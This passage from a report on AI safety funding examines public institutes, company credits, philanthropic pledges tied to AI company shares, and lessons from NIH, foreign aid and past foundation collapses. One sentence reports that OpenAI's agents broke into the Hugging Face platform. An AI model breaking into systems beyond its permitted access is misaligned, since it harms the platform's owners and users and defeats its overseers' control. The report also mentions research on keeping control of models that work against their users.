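Taking money from AI companies creates a further problem because the institute also tests their models. The grants are not much of a concern if the institute chooses the projects and the researchers can publish what they find. A dispute over a test result would be harder to handle if the company was about to decide whether to renew its contribution. Even if the institute's staff ignored the money, outsiders might doubt that they had. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing how much each partner contributes and asking for several years' money at once.

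Healey's biosecurity program relies more on companies. The government will spend £165 million on it, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in model credits, which let researchers use the companies' models without paying the normal price. At face value, the credits would make up as much as two-thirds of the lab's resources.

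The credits' face value overstates what the companies give up, because running a model costs them less than the list price. It may also overstate what the lab gets, because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. Credits can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. Their value also depends on the companies' later decisions about prices, access and which biological questions they let their models answer, since safeguards against weapons development can also block legitimate research. If either company withdrew, the lab would keep its building and public money, but it might have to buy the same service or rebuild its work around another model.

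The credits go to the new lab, so they don't add to the AI Security Institute's budget. But both programs depend partly on contributions from private companies, and those contributions could shrink if the companies do poorly, even if government funding holds steady.

### Canada, South Korea, Australia and the EU

Canada's institute also survived a change of leader, when Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau, from the same party, as prime minister in March 2025. Trudeau's government had set aside C$50 million for the institute over five years. Carney's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, put more emphasis on economic growth and less on regulation. The government's November 2025 budget provided C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure, more than 18 times the institute's original allocation. That sum included some money from earlier plans.

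The same government asked departments to find savings of up to 15% over three years. Canada's institute has some protection because its funding is planned over five years, but that funding averages only C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. A small cut could force it to close a whole team. Contributing to the Alignment Project is a sensible use of such a small budget, because it gives Canadian researchers access to a much larger fund without the cost of running one.

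South Korea has given its institute a stronger legal position. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research body, a week before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon and, during the crisis, passed an AI law that allows the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not guarantee it any particular amount of funding. The law took effect in January 2026 under Lee Jae-myung, a president from the other main party.

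Lee's government proposed to roughly triple national AI spending in 2026, to 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion). Most of that was for computing, industry and training, so, as in Canada, a rapidly growing AI budget is weak evidence that a safety institute is growing too.

Australia did not announce an AI safety institute until November 2025, although in May 2024 it had joined other governments in a declaration supporting cooperation between such institutes. The government committed A$29.9 million to the institute, which was due to open in early 2026, while moving away from an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. Governments can use an institute as a cheap substitute for regulation or to prepare for it. If a later Australian government did decide to regulate, the institute would probably need a bigger budget, since it would have to produce evidence that could withstand legal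 challenges from companies.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, has secure legal duties but has to find enough specialists to carry them out. In 2025 the European Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including ways to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. Contractors can start sooner than new officials and leave when the money ends. The office's longer-term funding depends on the EU's seven-year budget. The current budget ends in 2027, and the next one needs the agreement of every member state and the consent of the European Parliament. These requirements make EU funding slow to increase in an emergency, but also hard for a single new government to cut.

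## 2025–2026: Philanthropy grows and comes to depend on AI company shares

Private money for AI safety grew much faster than public money in 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2026 total would be more than all philanthropists together gave to AI safety and security in 2024, if Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate funding was roughly right.

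These figures are commitments, and the payments will come more slowly. August 2026 accounts for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. Some of the biggest grants cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to stay in control of models that may be working against their users, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three. If Coefficient Giving makes fewer such grants in 2027, its commitments could fall by half while its grantees' income keeps rising.

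Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the UK institute's chief scientist. That grant is about as large as the extra £120 million the British government announced for the institute in October.

Coefficient Giving also approves grants faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grant's investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman wants to get top mathematicians working on AI safety.

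Coefficient Giving is in a rush partly because it expects other donors to follow. It wants organizations to hire and plan now so that they can use new money well when it comes. This is risky because the organizations will have bigger payrolls whether or not the new donors give. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implied that Moskovitz was worth roughly $10 billion. Commitments of $1 billion a year to AI safety would be a tenth of that, before counting global health or animal welfare. At that pace, by Coefficient Giving's rules of thumb, the fortune would run out in under 20 years. The share actually spent each year is probably lower, since payments lag behind commitments and the estimate of Moskovitz's wealth may leave out money already in foundations.

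### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give far more. The nonprofit held about 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the October 2025 restructuring. Its tax filing listed holdings of about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity, and the rest was rights to more shares.

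The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. Nearly all of the grant money, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organizations, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, so hardly any was left for safety research.

Giving rose quickly in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programs. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

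The foundation has not published the share that goes to safety. Even its resilience program covers model safety, AI's effects on children, and preparation for biological threats. The foundation has published totals for some of its other work, including more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). Together, these come to about a sixth of $1 billion.

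The OpenAI Foundation has also made an initial $25 billion commitment to life sciences and AI resilience, without saying how it will divide the money or when it will spend it. No donor can take back the foundation's shares, which makes it more like an endowed body than like the FTX Future Fund, but almost its whole endowment is in one company. It is not legally a private foundation, so it is not subject to the 5% payout rule, which would require more than $8 billion a year on an endowment of $167 billion.

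### Anthropic's fund, staff and founders

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of charitable money that depend on those shares.

The first is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may choose to add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls these shares, and it has given no timetable for distributing them.

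This fund also seems unlikely to spend much on safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because that research also has commercial value. It mentions using the new fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI.

Staff donations are the second pool. About half of Anthropic's employees donate shares through a company matching scheme, which gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion in shares, which would bring in another $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Some staff care a great deal about AI risk, but others will give to global health, animal welfare or local schools, so neither figure is a forecast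 of AI safety funding.

The third is the personal pledges of the seven founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That percentage has not changed, but the estimated value of the combined pledge rose more than fivefold between January and November. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's fortune, which put the combined pledge at about $21 billion. Transformer estimated it at $37.8 billion in March. At the November share price, it was worth $112 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

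Anthropic told investors that the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided how much to give, to whom, or when. The first publicly known gift is a planned donation to Trump Accounts, a children's savings program. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to it.

### Smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and other donors. It recommended about $34 million in grants in its 2025 round, most of it for AI. Tallinn's fortune includes cryptocurrency, and he was an early investor in Anthropic.

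Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in February 2025. Much of its other AI work is unrelated to safety. For example, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes a partnership with the Louvre and the Sorbonne to study historical paintings.

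In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. Its members include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, which have old, diversified endowments, so it is the least exposed of the new commitments to a fall in AI shares. However, its priorities are democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, and Coefficient Giving would count only part of that work as AI safety.

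| Funder | Main asset behind the money | Strength of the promise | Money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune | Approved grants, with no promise of renewal | $351 million in 2025, more than $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's cryptocurrency and technology investments | Recommendations for donors to fund | Most of about $34 million in 2025 |
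| Schmidt Sciences | The Schmidts' Google fortune | Announced grants | $10 million in one 2025 program |
| Humanity AI | Ten foundations' assets | Joint public pledge | Unstated part of $500 million over five years |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | Foundation owns the shares but sets its own pace | Unstated part of $1 billion approved in 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic shares | Company controls the fund | None announced |
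| Anthropic staff and matching | Anthropic shares | Firm once a charity holds the shares | Unknown |
| Anthropic founders | Anthropic shares | Revocable | Unknown |

These rows can't be meaningfully added up because they mix grants with pledges and one-year amounts with five-year amounts. Coefficient Giving is still by far the most important source of money that safety researchers could count on in 2026.

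### From shares to salaries

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. While a company is private, employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers, apparently because many employees expected the price to rise. This suggests they were also not rushing to sell shares to fund grants.

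A public listing gives the shares a daily price and a large market, but insiders normally have to wait before they can sell. Most Anthropic shareholders face a lockup of up to 180 days, and the founders face one of up to 365 days. Both lockups could end sooner, after certain quarterly results, and the founders can release some of their shares at around 180 days. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

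When the lockup ends, an employee can give shares to a charity, often through a donor-advised fund. US tax law favors giving shares over selling them and donating the cash, because the donor can generally deduct the full market value and pays no tax on the gain. Anthropic then adds its matching shares, which carry no votes, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The fund can sell the shares and make grants, or hold them for years.

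A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that most newly rich AI donors will choose donor-advised funds, because that is what the financial industry is ready to offer them. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects younger donors to give quickly, though his business benefits if they open accounts. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give little at first because they are busy. He expected Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually.

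The value of pledged shares changes with the share price until the recipient sells them. Suppose an employee pledges 100,000 shares to a research group in four equal yearly gifts, and the group sells each gift immediately. If the shares trade at $80 when the first gift arrives, then fall to $40 before the second and stay there, the group receives $2 million in the first year and $1 million in each of the next three.

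| Year | Share price | 25,000 shares | With a three-for-one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $2 million | $8 million |
| 2 | $40 | $1 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $40 | $1 million | $4 million |
| 4 | $40 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Total | | $5 million | $20 million |

The group expected $8 million without the match and gets $5 million, even though the donor has kept the promise exactly. Its income falls by half in one year. The match leaves the percentage unchanged but quadruples the dollars at risk, from $1 million a year to $4 million. A group that hired based on its first-year income would have to lay people off or find another funder.

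A promise in dollars would shift the risk to the donor, who would need 175,000 shares to pay the full $8 million. A donor could also give all 100,000 shares in the first year to a fund that sold them at $80 and paid out $2 million a year. The research group would avoid the fall in price but miss any rise. Lockups prevent most Anthropic staff from selling this early, at least until spring.

A halving is plausible. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed two sessions later at $87.64, a fall of 21%. On the second of those sessions, the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell, so a donor with a broad portfolio would have done much better that day. TechCrunch valued the company's fund, the staff pledges and the match at $156 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. At $87.64, they were worth about $12 billion less.

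### When one industry backs most of the donors

AI safety has more rich donors than it had in 2022, but many of their fortunes depend on AI companies. Coefficient Giving's donors have diversified since Meta shares fell in 2022, but they were also early investors in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and the Schmidts' fortune comes from Google, which is also developing frontier models. A crash in AI company shares would reduce the wealth of all these donors at once.

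Funding safety research from AI company shares arguably matches money to need. If AI advances quickly, the companies will probably be worth more, so there will be more money when the world needs the research. If AI disappoints, there will be less money and also less to worry about. But share prices can also fall for reasons that make safety work more urgent. A serious accident could wipe out much of a company's value in a week, and so could a price war, even while models kept improving.

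A repeat of the clawbacks after FTX is unlikely. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argued that Anthropic staff earned their shares legitimately, so a crash would not expose charities to demands to return past gifts. That seems right for employees who stay solvent, and a company that donates newly issued shares gives up little that its creditors could claim. A charity would still lose most of a gift's value if it held the shares until they became nearly worthless.

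### Whether donors will fund their own critics

Someone who owns AI shares may be reluctant to fund work that could lower the shares' value, such as tests that embarrass the company, campaigns for strict liability and protests that demand a pause in AI development. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thought Anthropic's donors were unlikely to give much to groups that want development to stop or slow drastically, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It thought groups that run safety tests or do alignment research were more likely to benefit.

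Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, does now work at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But Elmore has a stake in the dispute because her group wanted the money, and a funder can turn down a protest group for many other reasons. To test her claim, outsiders would need to compare the applications Coefficient Giving rejected with those it accepted, and they can't see the rejected ones.

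Coefficient Giving has paid for some work that AI companies might dislike. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This is weak evidence about whether Coefficient Giving would fund work that Anthropic might dislike, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

Donors who give shares away irrevocably no longer profit from them, but they may still have other reasons to want the company to do well. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit can still give away more when Anthropic does well. An Anthropic employee who has donated half of her shares still owns the other half, and has a job and friends there.

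Independent advice helps more, as long as the adviser can make grants the donor would rather not make. Advisers such as Longview Philanthropy could fund an awkward investigation without asking each Anthropic donor to approve it. The fund could also sell its shares soon after receiving them, so that it would have no financial interest in the company's share price. The OpenAI Foundation is less independent of OpenAI because it owns shares in the company and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads its AI resilience program.

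Independent advisers who share a worldview may still give similar advice. Coefficient Giving has asked new donors to correct its "blind spots," but donors who simply follow its recommendations will reproduce those blind spots.

Recipients can limit whose money they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups best placed to do such reviews. As a larger part of the available money comes from AI shares, a strict policy rules out more potential funding, so it will be easiest to keep if funders like Humanity AI's older foundations are willing to pay for this work.

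### Political pressure on foundations

Foundations don't need Congress to approve their budgets, but the government taxes them, decides whether they qualify for tax exemption and can investigate them. All three powers became means of political pressure in 2025.

On his second day in office, President Trump issued an executive order against diversity programs, directing each federal agency to identify up to nine possible targets for civil investigation. Possible targets included foundations with at least $500 million in assets. In May, the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on investment income from 1.39% to 10% for private foundations with $5 billion or more. For a $6 billion foundation earning 5% a year, the annual tax would have risen from about $4 million to $30 million. The Senate dropped the increase before the bill became law.

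The threats became more specific later that year. Trump called for racketeering charges against the investor George Soros, a major donor to liberal causes, and a senior Justice Department official asked federal prosecutors to plan investigations of Soros's Open Society Foundations. In September Trump issued a presidential memorandum directing officials to investigate the funders of organized political violence and the tax authorities to ensure that tax-exempt groups were not financing it. Many nonprofits feared that the administration would use the memorandum against ordinary political opponents.

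None of these measures singled out AI safety, and none took money directly from a safety grantmaker. Foundations also have some legal protection. A 1998 law forbids the president to ask for a tax audit of a particular taxpayer, and a foundation that loses its exemption can go to court. But a foundation under investigation loses time and pays legal fees even if investigators find nothing, and a donor may abandon controversial grants to save its own energy, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

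Safety groups and their backers also faced more direct attacks. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would favor it. During its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, seeking information about their funders. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Hiring lawyers to protect its donors leaves a small advocacy group with less to spend on advocacy, and such disputes may lead potential donors to choose less contentious causes.

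Anthropic's political spending may make its donors a bigger target. By November 2026 the company had given $40 million that year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has promised not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but its opponents may not distinguish between the fund's money and the company's.

The government can also hurt a donor by acting against the company that the donor's wealth comes from. In early 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If a similar measure survived in court and lowered Anthropic's share price, then even without an investigation of any charity, it would shrink the staff donations,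 the company's match and the founders' pledges together.

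## What older fields show about public and philanthropic money

The funding record for AI safety since 2021 covers one crash in technology shares and one change of party in Washington. Medical research, foreign aid and nuclear security have much longer records, and researchers have measured the effects of some of the cuts in those fields.

### Medical research after its budget doubled

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government agency for medical research, passes most of its budget on to universities, hospitals and other outside institutions. Congress doubled that budget between fiscal 1998 and 2003, from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion, raising it by at least 14% each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The budget then grew by 3.2% in 2004 and 2.0% in 2005, and fell slightly in 2006, for the first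 time since 1970.

In cash terms, the cuts to the NIH budget after 2003 look mild. The worst year was 2013, when the budget fell by 5.0%, partly because of automatic spending cuts, and the largest fall from peak to trough was about 6%. But between 2003 and 2015 the budget grew by only 12%, while the prices of what laboratories pay for, including staff, rose by about 44%. NIH therefore lost 22.4% of its purchasing power in twelve years, mostly because its budget increases were too small to keep up with prices. In 2026 its purchasing power was still 10.3% below the 2003 peak.

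The sudden end of growth in NIH's budget also caused problems, because universities had expanded while the budget was doubling. NIH's most common research grant lasts four or five years, so a scientist who won one at the peak in 2003 needed a renewal in 2007 or 2008, when the whole budget could buy 8% to 11% less than in 2003. The Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums* describes "eroded purchasing power and many unfulfilled expectations."

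AI safety philanthropy is growing much faster than NIH's budget did, so organizations that hire in expectation of more growth could struggle even if their funders keep giving the same amount. The UK institute is more exposed to gradual erosion by inflation, since its funding settlement to 2030 is flat in cash terms apart from the extra £120 million.

NIH also has defenders that AI safety lacks. Its grants support more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 institutions, and patients' groups lobby for research on their own diseases. For fiscal 2026 the president requested a 40.6% cut, but Congress provided a 1.0% increase. The US center has supporters in both parties, but no patients' groups lobby for it, and closing it would affect few universities.

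### What a late grant does to a laboratory

Money from a stable national budget can still reach individual laboratories late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied NIH's most common research grant, the R01, between 2005 and 2018. They looked only at grants that NIH renewed, which excludes laboratories that lost their funding because their work was poor. More than 20% of these grants had a gap of over 30 days before the new money arrived.

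The researchers linked the grants to university payroll data and US tax records, which let them follow everyone in a laboratory, not just its head. They then compared how people's careers changed after a funding gap with how careers changed over the same period in laboratories that were funded on time.

In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised a worker's chance of having no US job by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was twice as large for graduate students and postdocs, at 6.1 points, while faculty kept their jobs. Of the people who lost US employment because of a gap, about half had apparently left the country, and nearly nine in ten published less than before. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their continuously funded peers, though this estimate is less reliable because it excludes people who stopped working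 or moved abroad.

Funding gaps did no measurable harm to workers in laboratories with several R01 grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so having a second grant mattered more than ending the delay quickly. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came.

The comparison assumes that without the gaps, both groups' careers would have followed similar paths. This is plausible because they had done so before the gaps, and anything else that went wrong in those years should also have hurt the laboratories with several grants.

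Many AI safety groups resemble the laboratories with one R01. They have one main funder, grants of a year or two, and junior staff without tenure. Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist grants in late 2022 lasted longer than the 30 days that Tham and colleagues count as an interruption. A grantee whose money ran out in November 2022 could have lost staff even if it later got a renewal.

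AI safety researchers probably wouldn't suffer the loss of earnings that Tham's postdocs did. A researcher who loses a nonprofit job can often earn much more at an AI company, and may even continue the same research there. But the nonprofit still loses the researcher, and the results may go unpublished.

### Foreign aid in 2025

Public funding can also shrink quickly. Aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record, according to preliminary figures from OECD (2026). NIH took twelve years to lose about the same share of its funding. Aid had already fallen in 2024, so the total fall over the two years is larger.

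Having many funders did little to protect foreign aid in 2025. Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2025* (2026) reports that 26 of 33 donor countries reduced their aid. The US cut its aid by 57%, Germany by 17%, and France and the UK by 11% each. The five largest donors accounted for nearly all of the decline, so the total depended on a few governments, which all made cuts at the same time. AI safety's rich donors could also cut their giving at the same time if AI shares crashed.

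The US cut shows that an agency's legal status may do little to protect it from its own government. In early 2025 the Trump administration paused foreign aid, then ended about 83% of the awards made by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), worth around $13 billion. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, report that the administration dismissed nearly all of the agency's 10,000 staff and that as many as 280,000 people working under contract also lost their jobs. USAID still exists in law, and Congress has since budgeted for an aid program with much of the scale of 2024's, which Kenny and Collinson describe as a program without an aid agency.

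Congress protected NIH's appropriation from the same administration, but funding alone doesn't bring back staff who have left. The US center's situation resembles USAID's in worrying ways. The administration has already changed the center's leaders and stopped its publications while its appropriation stayed flat. The center also lacks the legal foundation that USAID had, which wasn't enough to save USAID. But the administration wants to expand the center, whereas it was openly hostile to USAID.

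### Foundation giving after the 2008 crash

US foundations' assets fell 17.2% in 2008, but their giving rose 5.4%, according to Foundation Center's *Highlights of Foundation Yearbook* (2010). The table shows how weakly giving followed assets over the next few years. Figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Foundation assets | Foundation giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $682 billion | $44.4 billion |
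| 2008 | $565 billion | $46.8 billion |
| 2009 | $583 billion (early estimate) | About $45.7 billion |
| 2010 | Close to 10% below 2007 | $45.7 billion |
| 2011 | Virtually unchanged from 2010 | $46.9 billion |

The Foundation Center first estimated that foundation giving fell by 8.4% in 2009, and some accounts of the recession still use that number. Its later data, in *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011), imply a fall of about 2%.

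Several things limited the damage. Some foundations cut their own running costs or drew down their endowments, the Gates Foundation gave more, and living donors and estates kept adding money. Some foundations also based their budgets on the average value of their assets over several years. Suppose a foundation pays out 5% of its three-year average assets each year, and its assets drop from $100 million to $80 million and stay there. Its grants fall from $5 million to $4.67 million, then $4.33 million, then $4 million. The 20% cut is spread over three years, which gives grantees time to adjust.

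The steady total also hid many cuts. More than 45% of the foundations that answered a survey said they had reduced their giving in 2010. One very large donor can also make a whole sector look stable. Total giving passed its 2008 peak in 2011, but without the Gates Foundation it would have fallen by roughly 3% that year after inflation, according to Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Lost Ground to Inflation in 2011* (2012).

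People who gave directly were much less steady. According to estimates reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, total US charitable giving fell 13.4% over 2008 and 2009, largely because living donors gave 17.6% less.

Open Philanthropy behaved like the foundations, increasing its grants after its available assets halved in 2022. Most of Anthropic's employees and founders still count as living donors in this sense, because they haven't yet moved their shares to a charity. The 17.6% fall may understate how far their giving could drop, since many of the Americans behind that figure were giving out of wages, while these donors' wealth is largely in one company.

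### The foundations that Madoff's fraud closed

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff reportedly admitted that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme. Within days, at least five foundations announced that they would close, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake* (2009). The two largest, Picower and JEHT, had together given more than $50 million a year, supporting human rights, criminal justice, reproductive health and unusually risky medical research.

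Picower had an endowment, which it listed at $950 million in 2007, while JEHT had none and depended on a yearly gift from its founder. Picower was far safer on paper, but both had invested virtually everything with Madoff, so they failed together. An endowment protects grantees only if the trustees spread it across different investments. The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is also concentrated, although there is no suggestion of fraud there.

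JEHT told grantees that it could not pay outstanding grants or the remaining installments of multi-year ones, according to Youth Today. Two days before Madoff's arrest, it had announced a $4.15 million pledge to an elections project at the Pew Charitable Trusts, of which it had paid $1 million. The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), an Alabama group that represents prisoners, lost its largest funder and nearly a quarter of its annual budget (EJI 2009). EJI was challenging the life sentences of people sentenced at 13 or 14 in 20 cases, and could not afford to take on the 53 others it had found.

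Human Rights First, which lost more than $1 million a year from the two foundations, laid off 11 of its 68 staff and planned to cut its budget by over 20%. The recession was partly responsible, since the group had already cut $800,000 the week before the fraud came to light. Larger groups with more funders also laid people off, but one of them, the American Civil Liberties Union, had lost only about $1.5 million in pledges spread over several years, and its yearly budget was more than $100 million.

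Other donors responded quickly but replaced little of the lost funding. Within weeks, an online appeal and matching gifts from two foundations raised $1.2 million for four charities. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009) found that four months after the fraud came to light, no foundation had promised to make up JEHT's losses over the long term. The Vera Institute of Justice had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT that year and had received $200,000 from another foundation. Picower had spent more than $4 million a year on a group of seven Parkinson's researchers, four of whom got emergency grants of $75,000 each. JEHT's president said its funding would be hard to replace because few other funders worked on criminal justice and voting rights.

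Some of the money came back years later, when the founder's widow, Barbara Picower, opened a new foundation. JTA's *Foundation headed by widow of Madoff’s largest beneficiary grants $104 million* (2014) reports that the new foundation gave $104 million over two years. That is about as much per year as the Picower foundation and JEHT had given together. But the new foundation concentrated on medical research, poverty and the environment, so it did little to help human rights groups that had laid off their staff in 2009.

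The grantees' position was similar to that of FTX's grantees in 2022, who also feared clawbacks. In both cases, emergency money went to the best-known organizations, but no one replaced the lost funding for grantees in general. Both frauds were exposed while other donors were also losing money.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security is the closest precedent for a large AI safety donor changing its priorities. MacArthur had funded nuclear risk reduction since the 1980s and gave the field just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020. At the end of 2020 it decided to stop, though it was still wealthy, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. An outside assessment had concluded that its strategy was not clearly leading to its long-term goals in the time it had set. Grantees thought this judgment was unfair in a field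 where treaties take decades.

MacArthur told grantees about its exit in February 2021 and spent about $30 million more over three years, much of it as grants that organizations could use as they liked. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was grateful for the three years' notice but called the exit disruptive in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. John Tierney, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had not expected the decision but said his organization was stable and would adjust.

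The MacArthur Foundation had provided about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors gave to nuclear security each year. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected the field to lose about $5 million a year, or 11%, once MacArthur's last grants ended, because Longview Philanthropy planned to start giving about $10 million a year. Toma nevertheless predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain," because MacArthur's grants had been large, flexible and multi-year, and some grantees had few other major funders.

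The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) offers some evidence on what followed. It draws on 62 interviews conducted between December 2022 and July 2024, about half with grantees and half with outside experts and funders. Ten organizations that MacArthur considered essential to the field had received $12.8 million in flexible support. Nearly half had found some replacement money, but most of the ten still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees in another part of the program said that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of funding.

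The evaluation doesn't show whether Toma was right, because it relies on what people said while MacArthur's support was ending or had just ended, and it doesn't count the experts who left the field. Still, if only about half of a field's central organizations can find any new money with three years' notice and help from the departing funder, smaller ones with less notice will probably do worse. Most of the groups that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 were smaller and had less notice.

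Russia invaded Ukraine a year after MacArthur told its nuclear grantees that it would stop funding the field, and the foundation kept to its timetable. A donor that leaves because of its own strategy may leave just when the work becomes more urgent. In AI, that urgency could arise within months. The US center was only a few weeks old in December 2023, so a donor that began a three-year withdrawal then would finish it in December 2026 in a very different field.

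Nuclear security funding was also small enough for one new donor to replace two-thirds of MacArthur's giving with $10 million a year. Replacing the same share of Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 commitments would take almost $700 million. Only people newly rich from AI could plausibly supply that much, and they have promised very little of their wealth to AI safety.

### Who pays when public money stops

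Private companies replace some lost public research money, but their funding changes what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, followed about 18,000 people who had worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding had temporarily dropped by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such drop.

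The affected researchers lost 14% of their total funding. In fields that had any private funding, their funding from companies rose by 29%, but this covered only part of the loss. They published about 15% less, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more widely cited. Their chance of founding a high-tech startup fell by about 80% relative to the average, while their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. The extra patents were of lower quality and more often belonged to companies.

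These results came mainly from researchers who had no recent award when the cut came, as one would expect if the loss of money was the cause. The effects lasted even though the cuts were temporary. The most likely explanation for the patents is that federal grants leave universities free to publish, whereas company contracts usually give the sponsor rights over the results.

For AI safety, the loss of openness matters more than the patents. If public money for university safety research fell, AI companies could easily afford to replace it, but they might want to review papers before publication or steer work toward their own models. These findings apply less to philanthropists, who seldom want patents and often insist on publication.

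Donors have so far replaced only part of the lost foreign aid. Pollard (2026), in *New humanitarian players hit UN sidelines in search of galvanizing force*, quotes the head of one relief organization calling the response "very, very sort of ad hoc." Major foundations could not fill every gap, and some were reluctant to restore the old system even where they could. One new nonprofit, which aims to end child deaths from malnutrition, started with $100 million from the US State Department.

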